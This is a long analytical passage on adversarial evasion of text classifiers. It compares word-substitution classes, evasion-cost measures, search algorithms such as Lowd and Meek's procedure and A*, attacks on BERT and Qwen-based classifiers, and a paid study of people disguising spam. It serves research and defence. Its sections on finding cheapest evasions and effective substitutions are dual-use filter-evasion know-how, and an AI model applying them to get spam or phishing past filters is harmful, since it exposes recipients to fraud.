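The lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". Mrkšić and colleagues compared the vectors with human ratings of word similarity. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger embedding. The average human rater's correlation with the combined ratings was 0.78.

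The corrected vectors still contain errors. The neighbours of "expensive" include the verb "afford", and those of "British" include "London" and "BBC", which are related words but can rarely replace it. The stronger embedding still rated "bride" and "groom" as far too similar. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) criticises counter-fitting for moving each listed pair without regard to the surrounding words, and proposes a method that takes them into account. Counter-fitted vectors are still used. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to list the nearest substitutes for each word it targets.

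*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* gives an example of how word substitution can go wrong in spam. Its attack used counter-fitted vectors to change "your loan request" to "your borrower petition" in an email that a neural filter had labelled spam with 100% confidence. After this and a few similar changes, the filter rated the email 89% likely to be legitimate. The attack limited how far the average of all the word vectors could move, and one poor substitute in a long email barely changed that average. A limit on each word separately would have been stricter.

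### Spellings that differ by a few letters

Letter classes need no information about meaning. To count the strings that differ from a five-letter word in exactly $m$ letters, choose the $m$ positions and then one of 25 other letters for each. The number of strings with between 1 and $k$ changed letters is therefore

$$\sum_{m=1}^{k} \binom{5}{m}\, 25^m$$

Replacing up to $k$ letters in a five-letter word gives 125 other strings for $k = 1$, 6,375 for $k = 2$ and 162,625 for $k = 3$. Most of these strings are not words, and only those in the filter's vocabulary affect the filter, so with a 500-word vocabulary, a class has at most 500 members for any $k$.

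Counting substitutions misses some common misspellings. "Claerance" differs from "clearance" in two positions, although a typist would produce it by swapping two neighbouring letters. "Mony" can't be compared with "money" this way because the two words have different lengths. Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of inserted, deleted or substituted letters that turns one string into another, handles the second case.

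In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) considered attackers who can insert, delete or substitute one letter in each word, or swap two neighbouring letters, without changing the first and last letters. The sentence "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 possible versions. The variants of each word are easy to list separately, even though no one could list every version of a whole email.

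Similar spelling is poor evidence of similar meaning, especially in short words. With $k = 2$ letter substitutions, "cash" can become "cost", whereas two changes to "clearance" leave seven of its nine letters in place. A limit that grows with word length would be more sensible than a fixed $k$. An analyst could also exclude other dictionary words from each class, so that "cash" could become "cazh" but not "cast".

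### Characters that look alike and words that sound alike

Some character substitutions are almost invisible. For instance, the "a" in "paypal" can be a Cyrillic letter instead of a Latin one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, specifies a way to detect these substitutions by converting each string into a "skeleton". For text that runs from left to right, the conversion has four steps:

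1. Split accented characters into a base letter and a separate accent.
2. Delete characters that normally have no visible form.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, which is one or more characters chosen to represent everything that looks like it.
4. Split any accented characters that the replacement introduced.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. The Latin word "scope" and a lookalike string of five Cyrillic letters have the same skeleton. So do "claim" and "c1aim", because the prototype of the digit 1 is a small "l". But "w1nner" matches "wlnner", not "winner", even though Karlberger and colleagues used 1 in place of "i".

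The standard is mainly for identifiers such as web addresses, where the danger is a near-perfect imitation. Spammers and abusive commenters can use cruder imitations because their readers only need to guess the word. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database of spellings found online, therefore also matches "@" with "a" and "5" with "S".

*CRYPTEXT* groups words by sound, using a modified version of Soundex, an algorithm designed for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels, and replaces the remaining consonants with digits that stand for similar sounds. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530, but "money" and "many" also both become M500, so unmodified Soundex is too crude for word classes.

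Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, refined Soundex to find misspellings that people actually use. Their version treats look-alike characters as the same and can keep more than one letter at the start. Keeping two letters separates "money" (MO500) from "many" (MA500) but not from "moan", so they also limit the Levenshtein distance. A limit of 1 excludes "moan" but allows "mony". Stricter settings produce fewer false matches but miss more genuine variants.

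Le and colleagues applied this method to more than 18 million sentences and extracted over 600,000 variants. To check whether people use such spellings, they searched 34 million news comments for variants of more than 3,000 offensive words. About 56% of the variants from their method appeared there, compared with 7% of those from TextBugger, which generates misspellings by rule.

The comparison favours their method because it took its variants from online text. It still suggests that most strings within a letter or two of a word are not spellings that people use. However, a spammer can invent a new spelling that a list of existing ones will not include.

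### Why close words do not form classes

Suppose two words count as interchangeable when they differ in at most one letter. "Cash" is then interchangeable with "cast", "cast" with "cost", and "cost" with "lost". If the relation were transitive, as an equivalence relation must be, "cash" would also be interchangeable with "lost", but these two words differ in three of their four letters.

Distance limits in an embedding fail in the same way, because many small steps can add up to a large one. Choosing the $k$ nearest words can also produce links that hold in only one direction. For example, a rare word's nearest neighbour may be a common word that has ten closer neighbours. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* nevertheless uses the term "equivalence class" for inputs within a distance limit. The term fits some of the paper's other examples, such as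 DNA sequences that encode the same protein.

Having the same code is also an equivalence relation, so skeletons and Soundex codes divide strings into disjoint classes. The distance limit that Le and colleagues add makes the relation non-transitive, because two misspellings can each be one letter away from "money" but two letters away from each other.

Researchers have several ways to deal with chains of close words. For the four words above, with links between words that differ in one letter, they give these results:

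| Method | Result for "cash", "cast", "cost" and "lost" |
|---|---|
| Overlapping substitution sets | Only words next to each other in the chain are interchangeable |
| Joining whole chains | One class of four words |
| Clustering | One to four classes, depending on the settings |
| Mapping to standard forms | One or two classes, depending on word frequency |

### Keeping the sets or joining the chains

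Yang and colleagues keep a separate substitution set for each word. The attacker may replace each word only with a member of the original word's set, so repeated swaps cannot turn "cash" into "lost". This restriction suits a model of the attacker's loss, which always compares the final text with the ideal one.

The adjustable cost from the previous section needs a small change to work with overlapping sets, because "cast" might replace either "cash" or "cost" but cannot replace both. Suppose the attacker removes $R$ words and adds $A$ words in total. Let $m$ be the largest number of removed words that an analyst can pair with permitted replacements, using each added word only once. As an illustration that does not come from these papers, the cost could be

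$$R + A - (2 - p)\,m$$

Each pair adds $p$ to the distance, and each unpaired change adds 1. This distance equals the adjustable cost when the sets don't overlap, but when they overlap, the triangle inequality fails for any $p$ below 1. For example, the distance from "cash" to "cost" is 2, because "cost" isn't in the set for "cash", but going through "cast" gives a total of only $2p$.

An analyst who needs the triangle inequality could instead add $p$ to the distance for each step along the chain between the two words, up to a maximum of 2 per replacement. With $p = 0.5$, replacing "cash" with "cast", "cost" or "lost" would add 0.5, 1 or 1.5. With $p = 0$, all three replacements would add nothing, which is equivalent to putting the whole chain in one class.

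Some designers do put a whole chain of linked words in one class, because a classifier that reads one code per class needs each word to belong to a single class. Jones and colleagues linked any two words that could produce the same typo. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". "At" and "about" share no typo, but the chain through "abet" puts them in the same class, so the classifier cannot distinguish these two very common words.

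The Unicode Consortium also groups characters that are linked only through a chain of lookalikes, and acknowledges that its test may match too many strings as a result. For example, its data connect a Coptic letter to the Latin "c" through a Greek letter that resembles both. The Consortium considered measuring how similar the characters in each pair are, but judged that this would take much more computation and more sophisticated data.

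Chains of linked words become longer when an analyst combines several sources. If "money" is linked to "cash" as a synonym and "cash" is linked to "cast" by spelling, joining the two links makes "money" interchangeable with "cast". Keeping synonym and letter classes separate avoids this particular error.

### Clusters and standard forms

Clustering can split a chain of linked words where a link does more harm than good. Jones and colleagues start with each word in its own class, then repeatedly merge the two classes whose union most improves a weighted sum of two scores, stopping when no merger helps. One score is higher when all the typos of a word have the same code. The other is higher when different words keep different codes, and gives more weight to common words.

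The second score explains why the method is willing to merge some pairs and not others. For two words with frequencies $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the formula reduces to a penalty of

$$\frac{2\rho_1\rho_2}{\rho_1 + \rho_2}$$

If each word makes up 1% of a text, the penalty is 0.01. If one makes up 1% and the other 0.01%, the penalty is about 0.0002, roughly 50 times smaller. The method can therefore put the rare word "abet" in a class with a common word and incur only a small penalty, while keeping "at" and "about" in separate classes.

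Jones and colleagues compared clusters and joined chains on six language tasks, using the neural language model BERT. On unaltered text, BERT's accuracy averaged 86.2% with the original words as input, 76.1% with clusters and 72.7% with joined chains. Clusters therefore preserved more information than joined chains. The drop in accuracy partly reflects how many typos the classes had to cover, and narrower classes would probably make it smaller.

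Wang and colleagues instead map each word to a standard form, called its code. Their procedure goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. If a word has no code yet, it takes the code of its nearest neighbour that has one. If no neighbour has a code, the word becomes its own code. The procedure then gives the same code to any neighbours that still lack one. Each word ends up with exactly one code, so the classes don't overlap.

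The order of the words can change those classes considerably. Suppose that two words are neighbours if they differ in one letter, and that "cost" is the most common word in the chain "lost", "cost", "cast", "cash". "Cost" becomes its own code, and its neighbours "lost" and "cast" get the same code. "Cash" then gets that code from "cast", so all four words end up in one class.

If "cash" and "lost" are the two most common words instead, each becomes its own code. "Cast" joins "cash", and "cost" joins "lost". "Cast" and "cost" are in different classes although they differ in only one letter, so a class-based distance would treat replacing one with the other as a deletion and an unrelated addition. Word frequencies differ between collections of text, so two analysts who use the same embedding and limits could still assign different distances to the same edit.

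## How class size changes the attacker's cheapest evasion

The minimal evasion cost also depends on how the analyst groups words into classes. If the analyst merges classes into larger ones without changing the filter, this cost can fall or stay the same. For the adjustable cost with equal weights, it can never rise. Li and Vorobeychik's printed formula doesn't always follow this rule, although the costs they measured did fall as the classes grew.

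### Why merging classes cannot raise the cost

Suppose that swaps are free ($p = 0$) and every weight is 1. The cost of an edit is then the sum of the changes in the class totals, where a class total is the number of class words present in the text. If $d_C$ is the change in the total of class $C$, the cost is

$$\sum_C |d_C|$$

When an analyst merges classes $A$ and $B$, the total of the new class changes by $d_A + d_B$. For any two numbers,

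$$|d_A + d_B| \le |d_A| + |d_B|$$

The merger affects no other term, so it doesn't increase the distance of any edit. The filter hasn't changed, so the edit that evaded it at the smallest distance under the old classes still does. The minimum distance needed to evade the filter therefore can't be higher than before.

The two sides of the inequality differ only when the attacker removes more words than they add in one class and adds more than they remove in the other. Replacing "money" with "cash" gives a distance of 2 if the words are in separate classes and 0 if they share one. Deleting both words gives a distance of 2 in either case.

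The result also holds when each swap adds $p$ to the distance. This adjustable distance is a weighted average of the change in class totals, which merging classes can't increase, and the plain distance, which merging doesn't affect. Each removal-addition pair that the merger turns into a swap lowers the adjustable distance by $2 - p$. The same reasoning covers overlapping substitution sets, since adding words to a set leaves all the earlier pairings available.

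Equal weights matter here because merging a class of weight 1 with a class of weight 3, and giving the result a weight of 3, triples the distance that some deletions add. The larger classes must also come from mergers, because moving single words between classes can increase distances. For example, moving "cash" from a class with "money" to a bigger class with "cheque" and "card" enlarges the bigger class, but raises the distance for replacing "money" with "cash" from 0 to 2.

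In the extreme case, the whole vocabulary is one class. If swaps within a class are free, any two emails with the same number of vocabulary words are then at distance 0. A spammer could get past the filter by replacing the spam with an equally long note about a dentist's appointment, and the measure would count this as no change. A minimum evasion distance of 0 may therefore reflect overly broad classes rather than a weak filter.

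### A filter with five words

Suppose a linear filter gives "money" 2 points, "cheap" 1.5, "offer" 1, "cash" 0.5 and "deal" 0, and flags any total above 2. The ideal text contains "money", "cheap" and "offer", so its total is 4.5.

Without classes, the attacker needs at least two edits to evade the classifier. Deleting "money", the most suspicious word, leaves 2.5 points, which is still too many, and adding words never lowers the total. Deleting any two of the three words is enough.

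If "money" and "cash" form a class, the attacker can replace "money" with "cash" at zero cost, which lowers the total to 3. Deleting "offer" then lowers it to 2, so the minimal evasion cost is 1. If "offer" and "deal" also form a class, the attacker can send "cash", "cheap" and "deal", which total 2 and pass the filter at zero cost.

| Word classes | Cheapest evasion with free swaps | Minimal cost, $p=0$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=1$ |
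|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Delete any two words | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {money, cash} | Swap "money" for "cash", delete "offer" | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| {money, cash} and {offer, deal} | Swap both words | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the last column, a swap counts as much as a deletion. Unless the substitute has a negative score, deleting a word lowers the total at least as much as swapping it, so the classes don't help this attacker.

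A larger class doesn't necessarily help the attacker. When swaps within a class are free, the attacker picks the least suspicious substitute, so a new member helps only if it scores lower than the existing ones. Adding "funds" to the class of "money" and "cash" changes nothing if "funds" scores 3. Even a substitute that scores 0 would leave the total at 2.5, and the attacker would need one that scores −0.5 or less to get this email through by replacing "money" alone. As a class grows, the minimal evasion cost therefore tends to fall in steps, and many additions have no effect.

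Grouping words into a class can raise this filter's minimal evasion cost under the printed 2014 formula. Suppose an analyst puts "money", "cheap" and "offer" in one class and leaves the other words on their own. Deleting any two of the three words then has a cost of 3 instead of 2, because the formula also counts the word that remains. A zero-cost swap is impossible because the ideal text already contains every word in the class. The minimal evasion cost is therefore 3 under the printed formula but still 2 under the adjustable cost.

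### Finding a low-cost evasion

An attacker who knows a linear filter's word scores can find the exact minimum distance needed to evade it in two steps, provided that swaps within a class add no distance and all weights are equal. This method is an illustration and does not come from the papers discussed here. The attacker first replaces the words from each class with the same number of that class's lowest-scoring members. They then repeatedly make the single addition or removal that lowers the total score most, until the filter lets the text through. Choosing the most helpful change each time is optimal because every addition or removal adds 1 to the distance, and successive changes within a class lower the score less and less.

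An attacker who sees only the filter's labels has to search. The procedure that Lowd and Meek proposed for yes-or-no features starts from a benign email and makes it more like the ideal text:

1. List the words that are in one text but not the other.
2. Restore each listed word to its state in the ideal text, and undo the step if the filter flags the result.
3. Try to replace two of the remaining differences with one new difference, and again undo the step if the filter flags the result.
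4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither makes any progress.

Suppose the attacker starts from a benign email that contains only "deal". Putting "money" back gives a total of 2, so "money" stays. Putting back "cheap" or "offer" as well would get the email flagged. Removing "deal" is safe and leaves only "money". The plain distance between this email and the ideal text is 2, which is the true minimum.

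Lowd and Meek proved the limit of twice the minimum plain distance for linear filters and equal weights. The limit follows from comparing the result with the best text. Suppose the email has to lose $N$ points and the best text achieves this with $m$ changes. At least one of those changes must remove $N/m$ points or more.

Suppose the search has stopped at a text with more than $2m$ changes. Step 2 would have undone any unnecessary change, so if any one change is undone, the rest remove fewer than $N$ points. Setting one change aside leaves enough to form $m$ pairs. Together these pairs remove fewer than $N$ points, so at least one pair removes fewer than $N/m$. Step 3 could replace this pair with the strongest change in the best text, so the search can't have finished. The full proof also deals with changes that the two texts share. In the simulations, the worst result used 1.5 times the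 minimum number of changes.

The search that Li and Vorobeychik used for word classes extends this procedure and generally leaves free swaps in place. If every class contains one word, the search is identical to the original procedure and keeps its guarantee.

The guarantee fails with larger classes. In the five-word filter with both classes, the only evasion with cost 0 is the email containing just "cash", "cheap" and "deal", which differs from the ideal text in four words. The search again starts from the email containing only "deal", which also differs from the ideal text in four words. Every successful step reduces that number by one, so the search can never reach the evasion with cost 0. Because the minimum cost is 0, whatever the search returns costs more than twice the minimum.

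The extended search keeps the free swaps that the benign email already provides, but it doesn't look for new ones. It may therefore overestimate the minimal evasion cost, so experiments that use it may understate what a careful attacker could do.

Li and Vorobeychik describe the guarantee as covering the weighted plain distance, but the 2005 proof covers only equal weights. If weights differ, replacing two low-weight changes with one high-weight change can increase the weighted distance. Li and Vorobeychik also acknowledge that the guarantee does not extend to non-linear filters. The result is still always benign, whatever the filter or the classes.

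Other methods can find a provably cheapest evasion for more complicated costs. In *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) treat each possible input as a point in a network and each permitted edit as a link with a cost. They search the network with A*, which adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost and explores the input with the lowest total first. If the estimate is never too high, the first evasion A* finds is the cheapest.

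The adjustable cost fits this method if $p$ is above 0, since each link must have a positive weight. An analyst would give each swap a weight of $p$ and each addition or removal a weight of 1. The estimate that Kulynych and colleagues use for linear filters assumes an ordinary distance, so it could be too high when $p$ is small. Multiplying an estimate for the plain distance by $p/2$ would fix this, because the adjustable cost is always at least $p/2$ times the plain distance. If $p$ is very small, though, the estimate would be close to 0 and would barely guide the search.

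Kulynych and colleagues tested their method on 41 Twitter accounts that a linear classifier had flagged as bots. Evading the classifier took 2.2 changes on average. A* search, guided by an estimate of the remaining distance, examined up to 32 times fewer possibilities than a search without an estimate. Multiplying the estimate by 5 made the search about a thousand times faster, but guaranteed only an evasion within five times the minimum change. Every evasion it found in this test still achieved the minimum. The attacker has to know how the classifier works, so the results are more relevant to a defender checking their own filter than to a spammer with a test account.

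### Experiments with letter classes

In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik simulated attackers on three data sets:

| Data | Training items | Test items | Balance | Features available | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 3,172 | 2,000 | Equal numbers of spam and legitimate emails | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam emails | 1,158 | 289 | Five legitimate emails for each spam email | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
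| UCI internet advertisements | 476 | 119 | Four advertisements for each other item | 200 | 5 to 200 |

They trained four types of classifier on each data set: naive Bayes, a neural network, a linear support vector machine, and a non-linear one. A support vector machine separates two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. They kept the features whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign items.

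On the Enron data, the attacker's cost was much lower with letter classes than with the plain distance, and the gap widened as the classes grew. This is expected, because the class-based cost counts swaps within a class as zero. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the search finds evasions in which these swaps lower the cost.

In the appendix to the 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik again used the Enron data and four types of classifier, this time to compare the plain distance with classes that allowed up to two, three or four changed letters. They measured test error, the share of new emails misclassified after simulated attackers had altered the spam. Letter classes raised test error considerably, and larger classes raised it further, as one would expect if more attackers could find an evasion within their cost budget.

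The largest classes are too permissive to represent real spammers. If four letters can change, any four-letter word can replace any other, so "free" can become "team" without penalty. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from emails that no longer make a sales pitch. In the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer asked whether even one- and two-letter substitutions reasonably approximated more sophisticated attacks. Li and Vorobeychik replied that they meant to illustrate the general idea, and that a full analysis of other substitutions was beyond the paper's scope.

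Another reviewer thought the class-based attack didn't harm the classifiers much more than the plain one at the same cost budget. The authors agreed that the effect was smaller for the one- and two-letter classes in the main paper. They said it tended to be largest at a budget of 5, since a very small budget rarely allows an effective attack and a large one allows it under either cost.

The five-word filter shows why classes matter most when the attacker's budget is moderate. With $p = 0.5$, the minimal evasion cost is 2 without classes and 1 with both classes, so an attacker with a budget below 1 fails either way, and one with a budget of 2 or more succeeds either way. If swaps are free, even an attacker with no budget can benefit, but only when swaps alone get the email through. The paper's explanation suggests that this was uncommon with its smaller classes.

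### Does a smaller vocabulary help the attacker?

Designers often discard features to prevent overfitting, where a classifier learns accidental patterns in its training data. Li and Vorobeychik argue that this can make the classifier easier to evade. A word outside a linear filter's vocabulary adds 0 to the total score, so each discarded word may give the attacker a substitute. If "money" and "cash" usually appear in the same spam, a designer may see little benefit in keeping both, but if the filter keeps only "money", an attacker can replace it with "cash" to lower the spam score.

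The more classmates a word has, the more likely the filter is to ignore at least one of them. If a designer keeps a random third of the available words, the proportion in the largest Enron filter, there is a 67% chance that the filter ignores a word's only classmate and a 96% chance that it ignores at least one of three. The researchers didn't choose words at random, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

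Li and Vorobeychik tested the argument by varying the number of features and finding the smallest number that minimized the error. They reported that this number tended to be higher under attack, with both the plain distance and the class-based cost. Evasion also accounted for much of the test error when malicious traffic was heavy, and larger classes could make the increase greater.

In the exchange that NeurIPS published, a reviewer wrote that the shift to the right did not seem obvious in most of the plots, and that an unbiased reader might conclude there usually wasn't one. The reviewer therefore questioned whether evasion created a trade-off with overfitting, but found the rest of the paper convincing.

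The authors replied that many of the error curves have a fairly flat region. In those cases they chose the smallest number of features that minimised the error without an attack. They said the shift was then apparent in most plots, "at least to us". They named one plot where evasion seemed unimportant for choosing features, and said they did not claim the effect was universal.

The reviewer's objection is still partly valid. On a flat curve, a small random difference in error can move the minimum a long way, and a designer who picks the wrong point loses little. The plots are better evidence that evasion causes many errors than that it changes the best number of features. The way cost is counted may also explain some of the effect. If the cost covers only words in the filter's vocabulary and each has a weight of 1, the cost of any change is at most 5 for a five-word filter, so an attacker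 with a budget of 5 can make any change.

Some separate evidence supports the claim. When Li and Vorobeychik optimised a filter against simulated attackers, the filter used more features as the attackers' query budget grew.

### More substitutes can mean more queries

So far, a larger class has never harmed an attacker under the adjustable cost, assuming the attacker can find the best substitute. Finding it takes queries, which the evasion cost doesn't include, and a larger class may require more of them.

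Suppose an attacker can make three queries and must replace "money" to get an email through. If "cash" works and is the only substitute on the list, one query is enough. If "cash" is ninth on a longer list, the attack fails because the attacker runs out of queries before reaching it, even though the minimal evasion cost is the same in both cases.

When the attacker tries $T$ substitutes in random order and $g$ of them work, the expected number of queries up to the first success is

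$$\frac{T+1}{g+1}$$

If one of nine substitutes works, the attacker needs 5 queries on average to find it. With 19 substitutes, the average is 10 if one works and 5 if three do. A longer list therefore requires more queries only if the new words are less likely to work than the old ones. Against a linear filter, the attacker can also reuse a successful swap in other emails, which spreads the queries used to find it over a whole campaign.

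Lowd and Meek's simulations show a similar trade-off when the attacker has more words to add or remove. Against a naive Bayes filter, replacing a list of 1,000 common words with a 23,000-word dictionary reduced the median evasion cost from 34 to 23 but took about ten times as many queries. Against their other filter, the dictionary reduced the cost only from 12 to 10 and took about twelve times as many queries. An attacker who pays for each query might reasonably prefer the shorter list. The feature-reduction plots in the 2014 paper don't show this drawback because they are based on unlimited queries.

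Modern attacks on neural classifiers face the same problem. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, note that a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. A 20-word text has about 1.1 trillion with three substitutes per word and about 80 quadrillion with six. Practical searches check only a tiny fraction of these. A greedy search tries every single-word swap, keeps the best one and repeats, so the number of queries is roughly proportional to $W^2T$. Ranking the words by importance first reduces this to about $WT$.

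Yoo and colleagues kept the search method the same and compared three sources of substitutes: counter-fitted word vectors, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. The table gives the success rates of greedy search against BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Task | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
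| Yelp reviews | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Film reviews | 20.6% (35) | 59.4% (69) | 78.6% (214) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 19.8% (7) | 49.6% (19) | 87.3% (77) |

In every row, the sources with higher success rates also needed more queries. But the sources differ in both the number and quality of their substitutes, and the researchers applied different similarity checks to them. The averages also leave out failed attacks, so a source that succeeds on harder texts may average more queries for that reason alone.

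The search method can matter more than the list of substitutes. On Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, ranking the words first gave a success rate of 92.3% with 344 queries, about a tenth as many as greedy search. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people needed 10.9 queries on average to find a successful example, while some automated attacks used thousands.

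Longer lists also bring in worse substitutes. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that lists from counter-fitted vectors contained more synonyms than those from the two alternatives it examined, but still averaged only about one synonym per word, plus about one other form of the same word, such as a different tense. The paper notes that shortening the lists may remove invalid substitutes but often lowers the success rate. Longer lists may therefore succeed partly through swaps that change the meaning, which a careful analyst would leave out of a word class.

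Recent work has mostly varied limits other than class size. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) varied how many words an attack could replace, which resembles changing the attack budget rather than the class size. A limit of three words saved queries but kept success rates modest. In the same paper, replacing WordNet's substitutes with up to five per word from BERT brought no significant improvement on film reviews.

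In 2026, Liang and colleagues fixed the number of substitutes per word and allowed 100 queries per text. Their attack, which uses only the classifier's labels, succeeded against BERT on 47.5% of film reviews but only 9.7% of Yelp reviews, which are usually much longer. Against a version of the language model Qwen2.5 trained for each task, the rates were 32.1% and 3.9%. The attack succeeded more often as they raised the query limit from 50 to 500. The query limit can therefore seriously constrain attacks on long texts even when substitutes are plentiful.

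*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on Jev, a model that chooses between given options instead of writing free text. The table shows results for 97 SMS spam-detection cases that Jev originally judged correctly. The checked rate counts an attack only if two other language models gave the altered message its original label. The query figures are averages over four data sets, including this one.

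| Attack | What it changes | Success rate | Checked success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 14.4% | 3.1% | 115 |
| TextFooler | Words | 11.3% | 2.1% | 329 |
| SememePSO | Words | 23.7% | 8.2% | 2,027 |
| Charmer | Characters | 83.5% | 50.5% | 5,756 |

SememePSO was more successful than TextFooler but used about six times as many queries. The attacks differ in both substitutes and search method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of longer substitute lists. None of these recent experiments varies the number of substitutes per word while keeping their source, the search method and the query budget fixed. Such an experiment would need to check the altered texts as well as count evasions, because the checks removed about two thirds of SememePSO's successes and four fifths of TextFooler's.

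## What people did when word substitutions went unpenalised

Ke and colleagues paid people to get spam past a filter, scoring some attempts with the plain distance and others with a class-based cost. Average scores were higher with the class-based cost, and the difference was clear when the filter behaved consistently. The class-based cost can give the same email a higher score than the plain distance does, so the higher averages don't necessarily mean that people evaded the filter more skilfully.

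### The task and the payment

The researchers recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to stand in for spammers. Each person did one or two tasks, for a total of 482. In each task, the person had up to 20 attempts to edit one of ten spam or phishing emails so that it passed a hidden filter but stayed close to the original, which served as the ideal text.

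For each task, a program randomly chose an exact or noisy filter and a measure of closeness. The exact filter was the 500-word naive Bayes classifier described at the start. The noisy filter was the same classifier with 10% of its answers reversed at random. The measure was either the plain distance or the class-based cost as Ke and colleagues printed it, with classes made up of WordNet synonyms and words that differ in one or two characters.

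Participants didn't know which filter or measure they had been given, although they could ask afterwards. After each attempt they learned whether the email had passed and, if it had, its score and their best score so far. A blocked email scored 0. An email that passed with evasion cost $c$ scored

$$r = 100\,e^{-1.5c}$$

Each task paid \$1 plus 4 cents for each point of the best score, so payment ranged from \$1 to \$5. The paper describes this score as the best of all 20 attempts, but a footnote excludes the first five as practice.

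If $c$ were just the number of changed words, one change would reduce the score from 100 to 22, two to 5, and three to 1. A sample screen in the paper shows a score of 57, which requires a cost of about 0.37. The program therefore seems to have scaled the cost, perhaps by dividing it by the length of the email, but the main paper doesn't explain how. The comparison between the two measures would be hard to interpret if each had its own scale.

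Some emails were much harder to disguise than others, so Ke and colleagues normalised the scores:

$$S = 90\,\frac{r - \text{low}}{\text{high} - \text{low}} + 10$$

Here "low" and "high" are the lowest and highest scores anyone achieved on the same task. The lowest was almost certainly 0, since most attempts failed, so a blocked email had a normalised score of 10.

### Higher scores, but only with the exact filter

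The table shows the average normalised scores.

| Filter | Plain distance | Class-based cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 24.02 | 30.06 | 6.04 |
| Noisy | 19.98 | 20.58 | 0.60 |

With the exact filter, the average score was 25% higher under the class-based cost, a statistically significant difference. With the noisy filter, it was 3% higher, which was not significant. The normalisation adds 10 points to every score, and without those points the increases would be 43% and 6%.

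Ke and colleagues had predicted that people would do better when substitutions went unpenalised, and they describe the support for this as mixed. They suggest that the difference was smaller with the noisy filter (0.60, compared with 6.04) because substitutions made up a smaller share of edits there, 47% compared with 52%. That seems too small a change to explain a tenfold drop. People with the noisy filter also got fewer emails through, and the measures can only give different results for emails that pass, but this too would explain only a modest part of the drop. Chance may have contributed, since each combination of filter and measure had only about 120 tasks. The paper doesn't report a test comparing the two differences.

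### Why the noisy filter was harder to beat

The evidence that noise hindered participants is stronger. The exact filter blocked 77% of attempts and the noisy one blocked 82%. Random reversals alone should have lowered the block rate, because when a filter blocks most emails, more reversals let emails through than block them. If participants had written the same emails for both filters, the noisy one would have blocked only about 72%. To reach 82%, the underlying classifier must have flagged about 90% of what people sent, assuming that the reversals worked as described. Noise therefore interfered with learning more than the difference between 77% and 82% would indicate.

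Ke and colleagues also estimated the odds that the noisy filter would block an attempt, which are the probability of blocking it divided by the probability of letting it through. These odds were more than 20 times as high if the filter had reversed its answer to the previous attempt, and each earlier reversal multiplied them by about 1.5. A plausible reason is that participants whose email passed by luck kept working on a version that the classifier would normally flag.

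Ke and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to real filters. But a participant who resubmitted the original email 20 times would have had an 88% chance of getting it through at least once and earning a perfect score. A spammer who sends thousands of copies could benefit in the same way if the filter draws new noise for each copy. The noise would also block a tenth of legitimate emails. The researchers acknowledge that noise lowers accuracy and that designers have to weigh this loss against robustness.

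### Better evasion or a more generous score?

A slide in Li's *Secure Learning in Adversarial Environments* illustrates the problem with comparing scores from two measures. It shows an advertisement for a slimming product before and after someone replaced five words, for example "product" with "merchandises" and "weight" with "weigbt". The slide gives the edited email two scores, 5 and 1, which appear to be its plain distance and its class-based cost.

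Suppose the experiment's program divided every distance by 10. This email would then score 47 under the plain distance and 86 under the class-based distance, although the spammer made the same edits in both cases. If two groups of participants wrote identical emails like this one, the group scored with the class-based distance would appear much better at evasion.

Rescoring would separate the two explanations. An analyst would take every email that participants submitted and calculate its score under both measures, with the same scaling and normalisation for everyone. With the exact filter, this would fill in the two missing averages, $A$ and $B$:

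| Measure used for feedback | Scored with plain distance | Scored with class-based cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 24.02 | $A$ |
| Class-based cost | $B$ | 30.06 |

The reported difference is then the sum of two parts:

$$30.06 - 24.02 = (30.06 - A) + (A - 24.02)$$

The first bracket compares two groups of people under one measure, so it reflects a change in behaviour. The other part compares two measures on the same emails. The more generous measure would explain the whole difference if $A$ were about 30, and behaviour would explain it if $A$ were about 24. $B$ is a further check, because people who had learned to rely on free swaps should lose much of their advantage when the plain distance penalises those swaps.

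Some evidence on behaviour wouldn't need rescoring. The filter's decisions don't depend on the measure, so the share of emails blocked in each group would show whether people with the class-based cost got more past the filter. The share of edits that were substitutions would show whether they changed tactics. Ke and colleagues report both figures for each filter but not for each measure.

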